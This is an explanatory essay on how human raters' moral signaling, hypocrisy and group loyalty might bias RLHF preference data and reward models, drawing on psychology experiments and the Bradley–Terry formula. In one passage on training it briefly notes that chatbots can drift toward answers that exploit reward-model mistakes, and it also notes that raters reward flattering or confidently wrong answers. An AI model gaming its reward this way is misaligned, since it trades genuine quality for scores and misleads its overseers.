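# Moral signaling and what AI learns from human feedback

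## What learning from human feedback assumes about people's answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Chatbot developers adopted it because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. Some of these judgments are at least partly moral. People who voice a moral judgment also show others what sort of person they are, and they may choose their words with that in mind. If they do the same when they rate a chatbot's answers, the chatbot may learn how they want to appear as well as what they think is right.

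### One rating task

In *CoVal*, a study for OpenAI, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people in 19 countries each rank four chatbot answers to each of up to 20 prompts, then score a list of criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). In one invented prompt, a manager says women are too emotional for leadership roles and asks how to legally avoid hiring them. The criteria that participants favored on average for this prompt included two that are in tension, a clear moral objection to discriminating against women and a neutral tone that neither scolds nor applauds the user.

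In a simplified version of the task, a rater, meaning a person whose judgments of AI outputs become training data, chooses between two answers. Answer A condemns the plan and then sets out the legal risks. Answer B sets out the same risks in the tone of a lawyer's letter, without moral comment. The rater may think A is the better answer. Or she may find A preachy and personally prefer B, but not want to be recorded as someone who let the manager off. In both cases she picks A, and the company stores "A over B" next to the prompt.

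According to *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI used the participants' rankings and written reasons to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and published the data. Developers more often use such data to train a model directly.

### From stored choices to a trained chatbot

The standard pipeline follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers started with a language model that had already learned to imitate sample answers written by contractors. About 40 contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons. Records of which output a rater judged better, or what score the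 rater gave it, are called preference data.

OpenAI had selected the contractors with a screening test, partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and their ability to spot harmful outputs. They worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They also filled in a checklist about individual answers, which included whether the answer expressed a moral judgment. Other projects ask raters to explain their choices. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, three to five people judge each item independently, and each writes a sentence or two of justification.

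Raters can often indicate how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes scales with five or eight grades, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce these grades to "chosen" or "rejected" before training on them. The training data then doesn't distinguish a rater who slightly preferred A from one who found B appalling.

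The second step is to train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, a prediction of how much raters will like the answer. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The last step requires scores for a very large number of answers, and the reward model can score answers no human has ever looked at.

In that last step the chatbot answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Without a brake, the chatbot can drift into answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. So developers subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot departs from the model it started as. The quantity they maximize is the average of

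r(x, y) − τ · (divergence from the starting model)

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and τ sets how hard the brake bites.

Some developers leave out the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the stored pairs, a method called direct preference optimization. This method keeps the same assumption about how people choose, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Developers also let AI systems do part of the rating, or train toward written principles, and Lambert notes that outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models. Developers still use human choices, though. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to crowd workers, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names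 people's interactions with ChatGPT as possible training data, unless they opt out.

### The formula that turns choices into scores

A reward model can only infer scores from choices if its designers assume something about how scores produce choices. The usual assumption is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

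Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, the probability that a rater picks A is one half. If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Out of 1,000 raters, roughly 731 should pick A. A gap of 2 would raise the probability to 0.88, and a gap of 3 to 0.95.

Training does this calculation in reverse. Someone who knows only that 731 raters out of 1,000 chose A can take the logarithm of the odds, ln(731/269), and get back a gap of 1. Only the gap can be recovered, since any two scores that differ by 1, such as 102 and 101, would fit the choices equally well. Real datasets have far fewer raters per pair, so the reward model has to combine information from many pairs. It does so by minimizing the sum of −ln P over all the choices raters made. With a gap of 1 in A's favor, a rater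 who picks A adds 0.31 to the sum and a rater who picks B adds 1.31. Choices that the current scores make unlikely therefore have the largest effect on how training adjusts those scores.

The Bradley–Terry formula can be derived from a simple model of the rater. Each answer has some worth to her. When she chooses, she perceives each worth with a random error and picks whichever answer looks better. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, the formula follows exactly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it with the binary logit model, a standard tool in economics for choices between two options. In this model, each choice reflects a preference plus random error. The error favors neither answer, so it averages out over enough comparisons and leaves the preference.

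Specialists know that the formula is only approximate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends it because it gives a simple training objective, but warns that it does not capture every source of variation in preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways people's answers depart from it. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different quality decides each comparison. They also want different things, in which case the pooled score reflects a particular way of combining their preferences.

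One common fix, which Liu and colleagues review, gives each rater a reliability number β that multiplies the gap between the answers' scores. A rater with β = 0.5 would pick A in the example 62% of the time instead of 73%. This accounts for carelessness, but a low β only makes a rater's choices more random given the same scores. It doesn't correct for a thousand careful raters who all lean one way for a reason unrelated to the quality of the answer.

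Raters are already known to have similar biases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong, and Lambert adds that raters overvalue long answers and flattering ones. Moral signaling, if raters engage in it, would be another such bias, but probably a harder one to detect. Length is easy to measure, whereas a rater's wish to look decent favors many of the same answers as the rater's actual decency.

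High agreement among raters would not rule out that concern for appearances affected their choices. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Under the formula, two raters agree that often on a pair of answers when each has a probability of about 0.84 of picking the favored one, which corresponds to a gap of 1.6. That gap could be all preference, or it could be 1.0 of preference and 0.6 of concern for appearances, and the stored choices would look the same either way.

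Early RLHF researchers saw the general difficulty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) called it "perilous" to test a model with the same group of people who had supplied its training data. A good result shows that the model fits those people's evaluations, but not whether the evaluations capture what anyone really cares about. Ouyang and colleagues were similarly careful to write that they had aligned their model to the "stated preferences" of a specific group.

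### Signals, audiences and norms

A stated preference can part company with a private one in several ways, and the words for them are easy to mix up.

A *signal* is an act or statement that changes what others believe about the person who makes it, and that is shaped partly by that effect. Onlookers can learn something about a man's knee from his limp, but the limp is a signal only if he exaggerates it. Some signals take much more effort than others. Cooking at a homeless shelter every Saturday is better evidence that a neighbor cares than displaying the shelter's sticker in a window, because few people who didn't care would give up their Saturdays. Signals can be honest, though, and a neighbor with the sticker may care just as much. A rater's click on answer A takes about as little effort as a signal can.

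An *audience effect* is the difference between what people do or say when someone is observing them and what they do or say in private. For example, a customer might put a coin in the tip jar when the barista is looking, but keep it when the barista has turned away. An experimenter can measure this difference, but the term doesn't imply a particular cause. The customer might want to look generous, or eye contact with the barista might have reminded them that tipping is the decent thing to do.

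*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. The standard example is a patient who falsely tells her dentist that she flosses every day. Unlike an audience effect, it by definition shifts answers toward what others approve of. It can also persist in anonymous questionnaires if the habit of giving presentable answers is strong enough.

*Norm-setting* means answering according to how one wants others, or an AI, to behave rather than what one would do oneself. A father who drives ten miles an hour over the speed limit tells his daughter to obey it. He isn't saying this to look good, and he would say the same if they were alone in the car. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on his textbook, Lambert cites the economist Albert Hirschman for the related idea that people have preferences about their own preferences.

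Norm-setting makes the hiring example harder to interpret. A rater who would answer a friend's question about employment law without reproach may still want a chatbot that talks to millions of strangers to object. If she picks A for that reason, her choice differs from how she acts in private, just as it would if she were worried about her reputation. But she may have done exactly what the developer wanted, since the task was to say which answer a chatbot should give. Lambert lists whether raters follow their instructions or their own values as an open question in the field.

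### Five premises

The claim that AI systems inherit people's moral signaling, and are the worse for it, rests on a chain of five premises:

1. Moral judgments respond to what they do for the speaker's standing.
2. The rating setting triggers that response.
3. The resulting shift in the answers has a direction and is not mere noise.
4. Reward models learn the shift, and training against them preserves or enlarges it.
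5. The shift leads away from what an AI should learn.

Each of these premises can fail separately. People might care how their moral views look to friends and colleagues, but not how they look to a data company that knows them by a number. Then the first premise holds but the second fails. Or raters might feel watched but try to impress different audiences, with one hoping to seem compassionate and another unsentimental. If their shifts cancel out, the third premise fails, and "preference plus random error" is a fair description of their answers. In practice, training would then need more comparisons.

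The fourth premise is more about machines than people. A real shift in the data could be too rare for a reward model to pick up, or the limit on drift during training could keep most of it out of the finished chatbot. The fifth is partly an ethical question, so measurements of raters alone could not settle it. Someone who thinks people judge better when they are held accountable for their judgments can accept the first four premises and still welcome the result.

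The whole argument is therefore much less certain than any one of its premises. A reader who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion a chance of about one in three. The size of the shift also matters, because all five premises could be true of a small one. For example, a shift worth 0.1 on the reward scale would move an evenly split pair of answers from 50% to 52.5%.

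## Moral judgments as signals of good character and group loyalty

Premise 1 holds only if listeners think better or worse of people because of their moral judgments, and speakers adjust their judgments in response. Psychologists have much better evidence about listeners than about speakers. Listeners treat a moral judgment as evidence of the speaker's character, such as whether she would cheat a business partner, and they may also treat it as evidence of whose side she is on. The difference between signaling character and signaling loyalty matters for AI training because almost everyone prefers an honest partner, while rival groups each want loyalty to themselves.

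### Why punishing a stranger might pay

A commuter sees a man push ahead of an elderly woman in a line and tells him to go to the back. The commuter gains nothing obvious and risks an argument. Researchers call this third-party punishment and have long wondered why people do it. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, proposed that people sometimes punish because it makes them look trustworthy, and built a mathematical model to work out when punishing could have this effect.

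In the model, a signaler decides whether to give up some of their own payoff to punish someone else's selfishness. A chooser sees this decision, then accepts or rejects the signaler as a partner. Signalers are either trustworthy, meaning they earn the most by cooperating with a partner who trusts them, or exploitative, meaning they earn the most by cheating. The chooser wants a trustworthy partner but cannot see which type a signaler is.

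Punishing wrongdoers can reveal whether someone is trustworthy only if trustworthy people tend to lose less by it on balance. Jordan and colleagues give two reasons why they might. First, punishing deters future harm to others, so grateful victims or community leaders may reward the punisher. People whose neighbors return favors benefit more from such rewards and also have more reason to be honest. Second, trustworthy people tend to have more partners, who can protect them if the wrongdoer retaliates.

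In a hypothetical example, half of 200 signalers are trustworthy and half are exploitative. A chooser gains 10 points from a trustworthy partner and loses 20 to an exploitative one. Any signaler gains 6 points from being chosen. A signaler who punishes loses either 2 or 9 points, after subtracting any gain from deterrence. The loss is 2 points for 60% of trustworthy signalers but only 10% of exploitative ones.

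A signaler who gives up 2 points to punish and is then chosen comes out 4 points ahead. One who would have to give up 9 points would end up 3 points behind, and so doesn't punish. The punishers are therefore 60 trustworthy people and 10 exploitative ones, and a chooser who accepts one of them gains (60 × 10 − 10 × 20)/70, or about 5.7 points on average. The non-punishers are 40 trustworthy people and 90 exploitative ones, and a chooser who accepts one of them loses about 10.8 points on average. Choosers should therefore accept only punishers, which is what makes punishing worthwhile. Neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone. If nobody were watching, none of the 200 signalers would punish, since each would lose at least 2 points and gain nothing.

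The general conditions compare how well each cost separates the two types with what the chooser stands to win or lose. Let b be the share of trustworthy people times the gain from one of them (here 0.5 × 10 = 5), and c the share of exploitative people times the loss from one (0.5 × 20 = 10). Punishment can work as a signal when

P(low cost | trustworthy) / P(low cost | exploitative) > c/b

P(high cost | exploitative) / P(high cost | trustworthy) > b/c

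In the example, the first line is 6 > 2 and the second is 2.25 > 0.5. If 40% of exploitative people could also punish at little loss to themselves, the first ratio would drop to 1.5, and choosers would lose by accepting even the punishers. Even when the signal works, one punisher in seven is exploitative, and 40 trustworthy people look bad because they happened to face a large loss from punishing.

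The model's less obvious prediction is that people will stop punishing if they can also help the victim directly. Helping should distinguish trustworthy people from exploitative ones better than punishing does, since it takes the same willingness to sacrifice for someone else that a good partner needs. Suppose that 90% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative people find helping easy, regardless of how hard they find punishing. The group that finds punishing easy but helping hard would then consist of 6 trustworthy and 9 exploitative people, and a chooser who accepted one of them would lose 8 points on average. Choosers therefore ignore punishment and reject anyone who punishes but passes up a chance to help.

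### Did punishers earn trust, and deserve it?

Jordan and colleagues tested these predictions with about 1,200 pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The signaler could fine a player who had refused to share money with another, could share money herself, or could do both in separate rounds, depending on the condition. A chooser then decided how much money to send her based on what she had done. The experimenters tripled this money, and the signaler decided how much to give back. She knew from the start that the chooser would take her earlier behavior into account.

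| | Punishing, no chance to help | Punishing, with a chance to help | Helping, no chance to punish | Helping, with a chance to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalers who did it | 41% | 30% | 81% | 82% |
| Extra trust from choosers (percentage points) | 16 | 4 | 39 | 37 |
| Extra money returned (percentage points) | 8 | −0.3 | 25 | 22 |

Choosers trusted punishers more than non-punishers, and punishers did return more money. When the signaler also had a chance to help, the difference in trust shrank and the difference in money returned disappeared. Helping kept nearly all of its value as a signal whether or not people could punish.

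The fall in punishing from 41% to 30% is the best evidence here about speakers. The chance to help somebody else didn't make selfishness less bad, so the drop suggests that some people had been punishing partly to look good to the chooser. But the drop could have other explanations, such as people feeling that they had done enough after sharing money in one round.

In another experiment, choosers played a game in which a vengeful partner would reject a low offer, so they would do best by giving such a partner more. They gave punishers only 3 percentage points more, compared with 16 in the original game, so they probably did not see punishers mainly as people who were dangerous to cross. Jordan and colleagues did not vary how much different people stood to lose by punishing, so they did not directly test the part of the model that says trustworthy people lose less by it.

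### When the signal is only words

Moral signals can impress people even when they require little sacrifice. This matters for AI training because a person who rates chatbot answers doesn't fine anyone. If signals had to involve a large sacrifice to work, her judgments should impress nobody, and premise 1 would matter little there. Kupfer and Tybur (2023), in *Third-party punishers who express emotions are trusted more*, compared fines with facial expressions in three experiments. An onlooker could react to a selfish player by choosing a photograph of an angry or disgusted man, with a caption such as "I am angry". Other participants then decided how much of 30 cents to entrust to the onlooker.

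In the second experiment, participants entrusted about 19 cents to people who expressed anger and about 12 to people who could have done so but chose a neutral face. Disgust had a similar effect. People who paid to impose a fine received 11.5 cents and people who declined to pay received 9.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Kupfer and Tybur suggest that fines are ambiguous because people might impose them out of spite or revenge, whereas expressing moral anger makes the motive clearer.

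In the third experiment, onlookers could now express an emotion, impose a fine, do both or do neither. Those who did both received the most, 16.8 cents. A fine alone earned 13.5 cents, an expression alone earned 11.6, and doing neither earned 9.5. An angry face seems to earn people less when they could also have paid to impose a fine and didn't. Jordan and colleagues found much the same about punishing and helping. Kupfer and Tybur also cite earlier experiments with mixed results. Punishers gained trust in some but not in others, and in one experiment people hid severe punishments from potential partners.

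Simpson, Harrell and Willer (2013) tested verbal judgments more directly in *Hidden Paths from Morality to Cooperation*. They showed 69 students two other people's ratings of a plagiarist. One rater had called him "very" immoral, selfish, unfair and dishonest, and the other had chosen "slightly" each time. The students then had to choose one of the raters as a partner in a game that required trust, and 75% chose the harsher one. On average, the students were also willing to send the harsher rater $5.90 out of $10, compared with $4.36 for the milder one.

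To check whether the students simply agreed with the harsher judge, Simpson and colleagues had 79 other people rate the plagiarist before seeing a harsh, a middling and a mild judge. Their ratings fell between those of the mild and the middling judge, but they still considered the harsh judge the most moral and the most trustworthy. If this result is general, a speaker can gain by condemning wrongdoing more strongly than her listeners would, and more strongly than she privately thinks it deserves. Such an incentive could distort ratings. However, the samples were small, and Simpson and colleagues deliberately chose an offense that almost everyone disapproves of.

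People who judge others harshly may also deserve some of the trust they receive. In another of these experiments, 75 students sat alone at computers, and some of them watched what they believed was another participant unfairly giving himself the better of two tasks. Simpson and colleagues asked some of those who had watched to judge how fair, selfish and kind he had been. Later, everyone decided how much of $30 to return to an anonymous partner. Those who had judged him returned $14.96 on average, compared with $11.88 for those who had watched without judging. The researchers' explanation is that people who condemn others start to see themselves as more moral and then behave accordingly. In Jordan and colleagues' model, by contrast, punishing reveals trustworthiness that people already had.

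### Helping victims and refusing to sacrifice them

People can sometimes look better by helping a victim than by punishing the wrongdoer. *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* (Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman, 2021) reports 24 studies, most of which used a hypothetical game, with 21,296 participants in total. In the basic version, one player takes 50 cents from another. An onlooker can then spend 10 cents either to take 50 cents from the thief or to give 50 cents to the victim. Participants rated onlookers who compensated the victim as more moral and trustworthy than those who punished the thief. Even participants who said they would punish the thief rated compensators higher. Punishers' average ratings were still above the midpoint of the scale. But when asked what a very untrustworthy and immoral person would do, 93% of participants expected that person to punish.

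Someone who rates chatbot answers in order to look good might therefore prefer an answer that shows concern for the victim over one that attacks the wrongdoer. In the hiring example, they might prefer an answer that dwells on what the women would lose over one that scolds the manager.

In moral dilemmas, people show a similar preference for those who avoid doing harm. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Pushing him is the utilitarian choice because it saves more lives, while refusing is the deontological choice, based on the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett reported in 2016 that people had more trust in those who refused to sacrifice one person to save others than in those who would do it. According to *The Effects of Social Perception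 on Moral Judgment* (Jin and Peng, 2021), this extra trust also appears in economic games. One explanation is that a partner who treats certain acts as off limits is safer than one who might sacrifice you to save more people.

Jin and Peng found similar reactions among 210 Chinese college students, who read a fictional student's answers to three dilemmas and rated the student from 1 to 7. They rated the student who refused to sacrifice anyone as more moral than the one who accepted the sacrifice (4.78 against 3.57) and warmer (4.91 against 3.79), but less competent (4.07 against 4.65). An answer that impresses one audience might therefore not impress another. For example, a nurse might want to seem warm to her patients, while a general might prefer to seem competent.

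### Morality as a way of choosing sides

The theories so far assume that people judge one another mostly as potential partners. But moral judgments also come up in fights, where bystanders have to decide whom to support. *A solution to the mysteries of morality* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2013) argues that moral judgment evolved for making this decision. *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment* (DeScioli, 2016) illustrates the idea with a desert island where a large man demands your food. Telling him that he is wrong won't help if nobody else is there, but if fifty other people are there, a good moral argument could bring dozens of them to your defense.

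Bystanders to a quarrel could support whoever has more power. That keeps them on the winning side, but it teaches the powerful that they can exploit everyone else. If bystanders instead support their friends, the two sides tend to be evenly matched, and a small quarrel can turn into a brawl. When ten bystanders split five against five, each faces six opponents, counting the person the other side supports. If all ten oppose the same person, each faces only one.

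Moral rules can get all ten onto the same side. If everyone opposes whoever stole, they agree without consulting each other, and the same powerful man doesn't win every time. DeScioli thinks this explains why people care so much about which act someone committed, even when a forbidden act would do more good. On this view, people condemn pushing the man off the footbridge because a rule against killing lets bystanders agree on whom to oppose. In the explanation from trust, refusing to push is attractive because of what it reveals about a partner, and both explanations could be partly right.

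In DeScioli's account, moral judgment is an alternative to loyalty as a way of taking sides in a dispute, although side-taking is often grouped with loyalty. It works only if people are sometimes willing, or at least appear willing, to oppose their own friends and family. Agreeing with each other also matters more to bystanders than which rule they choose. For example, a rule against stealing and a rule against refusing to share could both settle a dispute over food, with opposite results. People therefore have a reason to judge as they expect others to judge. The evidence for the theory is mostly that it fits known patterns in moral judgment, such as people condemning acts they admit are harmless. This fit does not directly show that people change a judgment when different bystanders are watching.

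### Alliances and principles

Alliance theory gives loyalty a much larger role. In *Strange Bedfellows*, Pinsof, Sears and Haselton (2023) argue that people's political beliefs come mainly from their alliances, and much less from deep values such as equality or respect for authority. Supporters of a party defend its allies with whatever moral principles help at the time. Their beliefs can therefore combine incompatible principles, and those beliefs change when the alliances change.

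In one experiment that fits this view, participants considered an insurance company that charged higher premiums in a high-risk neighborhood. Their opposition to the policy depended strongly on the residents' demographics, which shouldn't matter much if people opposed it out of a general commitment to equality. Pinsof (2018) had earlier tested the theory in his dissertation, using survey data from US elections. On every policy he examined, the theory predicted people's positions better than how committed they were to equality.

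Critics doubt that values matter so little. In *Distinguishing between Worldview Conflict and Shared Alliances*, Brandt and Cassario point out that people may dislike rival groups because they think those groups hold different values, and that much of the evidence fits both this explanation and one based on alliances. For example, a Republican might dislike feminists for voting for Democrats or for what they believe.

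Brandt and Cassario looked for cases where perceived values and political alliances predict different attitudes toward a group. One is American Muslims, whom people see as fairly conservative but who mostly vote for Democrats. Republicans like Muslims less than Democrats do, as alliance theory would predict, whereas they should like them more if only perceived values mattered. Across 16 groups in a 2016 US survey, however, perceived ideology and actual votes predicted partisan dislike about equally well, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.81. Each still improved the prediction when the researchers put both into one analysis. Sixteen groups are not many, and Brandt and Cassario say they did not test causation, but their results give some reason to think that both alliances and values matter.

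Alliance theory could be right without people adopting moral positions to show loyalty. A woman who defends her party's allies may want to win the argument for them, without thinking about how her own side sees her. But her friends may well approve, which gives her a further reason to keep doing it.

### Grandstanding and silence

Some speakers do want the credit. The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke say that someone grandstands when she contributes to a public moral discussion because she wants others to think her morally impressive. She may believe every word and still be talking mainly for the admiration. One typical result they describe is "ramping up", in which each speaker makes a stronger claim than the last to avoid looking less committed. The students who trusted the harshest judge of plagiarism would have rewarded speakers for doing this.

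The psychologist Joshua Grubbs, working with Tosi, Warmke and others, developed a questionnaire on moral grandstanding. People report how far they share their moral beliefs to gain respect, and how far they do it to shame those who disagree. In surveys published in 2019, people with higher scores reported more conflict over moral and political issues in their daily lives. This suggests that some people recognize the motive in themselves. But people who grandstand have a reason not to admit it, so the surveys do not establish how common the motive is. They also cannot show how much it changes what people say.

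Social pressure can also keep people quiet or make them say the opposite of what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misrepresent what they want because they expect social punishment for telling the truth. Unlike a grandstander, who may be sincere, someone who falsifies a preference knows that her public answer differs from her private one.

Kuran explains how this can hide the views of a whole population. Imagine ten employees who all privately dislike a company policy. One will object whatever the others do. Two will object once two others have, and the remaining seven are waiting for three others, four others, and so on up to nine. Only the first person speaks up, and the policy looks popular. If one of the two people waiting for two objectors becomes willing to follow just one, she speaks up, then the other does, and so on until all ten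 have objected, even though nobody's opinion of the policy has changed. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many of the people who took part.

High agreement among raters could likewise hide what they privately think.

### Different groups reward different answers

If people judge to please their own group, the effect on their answers depends on the group. Simpson and colleagues expected that on divisive issues such as abortion, listeners would trust only people who shared their views, but they did not test this. Dhaliwal and colleagues found a similar pattern that they had not predicted. They asked 981 people how much money they would hypothetically send to someone who had either punished a thief or compensated the victim. Those who would have punished sent more to punishers, and those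 who would have compensated sent more to compensators. The researchers had no explanation for this, since participants in their other studies preferred compensators as partners regardless of what they would have done themselves.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how such loyalties could affect preference data. Suppose every rater privately thinks two answers to a question about gun control are equally good. Raters from one political group lean toward answer A by 0.5 on the reward scale to show their political loyalty, and raters from the other group lean toward B by the same amount. The first group picks A 62% of the time and the second 38%. If the groups are the same size, the choices split evenly and the reward model learns no difference. If 80% of the raters belong to the first group, A wins about 57% of the comparisons. The reward model then scores A about 0.3 higher than B, a gap that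 comes entirely from signaling.

A developer could reduce this problem by balancing the groups. That wouldn't work for signals of good character, because nearly all raters want to appear to be on the same side about plagiarism or sex discrimination. The preference for people who refuse to sacrifice others also seems widely shared, since the Chinese students in Jin and Peng's study reacted much as Western participants had. Premise 3, that the shift has a direction, is therefore more plausible for character than for loyalty, unless most raters come from one group.

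### Why people judge and what they want when they do

Some theories of moral judgment don't give reputation a central role. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues start from the idea that the best moral judgments are those that rational people would agree to if they bargained with one another. Real people have too little time and brainpower to work out every bargain, so they rely on shortcuts. For example, most people would let a man with a bleeding hand go first at the pharmacy without needing to impress anyone, and they can see at once that the others in line would agree.

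A 2026 commentary argues that this theory pays too little attention to how people see one another. According to the commentary, moral judgments also show what kind of person the speaker is, and this guides how people think about moral questions in the first place. Kuhlmeier and Dunfield similarly argue in *The third axis* that the theory starts too late, because people have to find someone who will keep an agreement before they can make a good one. Both objections concern what a complete theory should include. They add no new measurements and are compatible with the view that people often judge by asking what would be fair.

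A bigger problem for premise 1 is that a function is different from a motive. Parents may love their children because loving parents left more descendants, but a father who gets up at night to comfort his baby isn't trying to spread his genes. Likewise, moral outrage might exist because it earned our ancestors trust, but a woman who feels it today might be thinking only about the victim. Jordan and colleagues write that punishers need not be consciously trying to look trustworthy, and that outrage may drive them even in anonymous settings, where it can't earn them anything.

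This objection defeats the cynical version of the premise, in which people mostly pretend. But a sincere rater's answers could still have been shaped by what earns approval. If years of praise and blame have taught her to react strongly to sexism and mildly to tax evasion, she will rate chatbot answers that way even when nobody is looking. Psychologists might call this an internalized reputation concern, a habit of judging as if watched. It is harder to correct than a lie, because her private answer is the same as the one she gives, so a better question would not bring out a different one.

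Signals can also be accurate about the speaker's character. Punishers in the original experiment returned more money when they had no chance to help, and Dhaliwal and colleagues found that people who chose to compensate victims scored lower on narcissism and psychopathy. Some philosophers defend virtue signaling partly because it gives others useful information. But a reward model is supposed to learn about the answers, not the character of the person rating them. Someone who calls plagiarism "very immoral" may be unusually honest, even if plagiarism is only moderately bad. Although her rating could help a developer hire trustworthy people, it might mislead a developer deciding how severely a chatbot should speak to a plagiarist.

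It remains uncertain how much speakers adjust their judgments in the moment. In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2024) studied this using the rather abstract question of whether moral claims are true for everyone (objectivism) or only relative to a point of view (relativism). Participants saw relativists as more tolerant and as having better characters, and objectivists as more serious about morality. These impressions varied with whether people agreed about the moral issue at hand. When asked to answer in the way that would most impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them, participants tailored their answers to that person. They did not do so when told only that such a person would evaluate them.

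Moss and colleagues suggest that either the announcement failed to make participants care about the evaluation, or reputation influences these judgments less than its effects on listeners would suggest. Dhaliwal and colleagues found a similar gap between knowing what looks good and doing it. Their participants correctly predicted that others would think better of them for compensating a victim than for punishing a thief, yet 39% still said they would punish. But some of Jin and Peng's students changed their answers to moral dilemmas to suit a job they were preparing to interview for. A job interview gives people a much stronger reason to care what others think than a line of text in an online survey does, and rating chatbot answers for a company may be more like the survey.

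## Moral hypocrisy and motives people hide from themselves

If people shape their moral judgments partly to look good, they should sometimes behave worse than they talk. Psychologists and economists have found many such gaps between words and behavior, but a gap alone doesn't reveal its cause. Suppose a man says he would return a lost wallet, then keeps one he finds. He might have been lying, he might have believed what he said but been wrong about himself, or he might have meant it but given in to temptation when he counted the cash. The cause matters for AI training because a promise of anonymity could make a lying rater more candid, but it wouldn't change the answer of a rater who already believes their own answer.

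### The coin that favored its owner

The psychologist Daniel Batson uses the term moral hypocrisy for wanting to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, Kobrynowicz and colleagues, 1997) describes three experiments in which participants divided two tasks between themselves and an anonymous partner. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered nothing. In the first experiment, 16 of 20 participants gave themselves the better task, although only one said afterwards that this was moral.

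In the second experiment, the researchers suggested flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 participants flipped one in private, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. Fair flips would favor at least nine out of ten people only about 1% of the time. If the coin went against five of the ten, four of those five must have ignored it or flipped again. In the third experiment, participants could let the experimenter assign the tasks, and they were more likely to accept the assignment when it favored them.

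Flipping a coin in private improved participants' opinion of themselves even when they ignored the result. In *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* (Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange, 2019), people who flipped the coin and then cheated still felt morally superior to those who had simply taken the better task. *Moral Hypocrisy* (Batson, Thompson and colleagues, 1999) considered two ways people might cheat and still think well of themselves. They could misperceive what they had done as fair, or they could avoid comparing it with their moral standards. The experiments pointed to the second. When participants sat in front of a mirror, which tends to make people compare themselves with their own standards, those who flipped the coin gave themselves the better task about half the time.

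In *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen tested some less damning explanations for the cheating. They found no support for the idea that people cheated because they weren't thinking about social standards, or that people who flipped the coin rated themselves as more moral only because some of them had won honestly. But another charitable explanation fits the data: people might flip the coin hoping to win fairly, and look for excuses only after they lose. The flip would then be sincere, even though the result would look the same as a planned deception.

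Dong and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 1,151 Americans, who chose between a 5-minute and a 20-minute arithmetic task. In the first and third studies, participants could flip their own coin. In the second, they could use a computerized randomizer, which always assigned them the long task.

| | Study 1 (218 people) | Study 2 (326 people) | Study 3 (607 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the short task outright | 45% | 22% | 53% |
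| Took the long task outright | 9% | 6% | 7% |
| Chose the coin or randomizer | 46% | 72% | 40% |
| Of these, ended up with the short task | 68% | 88% | 69% |

Cheating therefore replicates, but in the two coin studies it was less common than in the original. If half of the participants lost the flip, a little under 40% of the losers must have claimed the short task anyway, so most losers were honest. In Study 2 nearly everyone cheated, even though the researchers could see it. Participants may have doubted that the randomizer was random, as Dong and colleagues suggest, or thought they were free to start either task.

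Dong and colleagues also tested whether feeling morally superior makes people more honest or only more eager to look honest. In Study 3, they told some participants that a personality test had rated them more moral than about 90% of others, and told the rest they were average. Of those told they were superior, 51% chose the coin or the long task, compared with 43% of the others. Among those who flipped the coin, both groups cheated about equally often. People who said being moral was important to them also chose the fair-looking options more often, but did not cheat less.

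This fits the idea that people who care about morality partly care about appearing moral. But the evidence about private behavior is imprecise, because only 242 people flipped a coin in Study 3. The data don't rule out an effect on honesty as large as the effect on the first choice. That choice was also "public" only in that the researchers could see it, much as a data company can see a rater's clicks.

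### Avoiding inconvenient facts

People can also protect their image by not finding out whether they are hurting someone. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had participants choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In one version, taking $6 left another person with $1, while taking $5 gave that person $5. In the other version, taking $6 was better for both. Participants did not know which version they were playing, but could find out for free by clicking a button.

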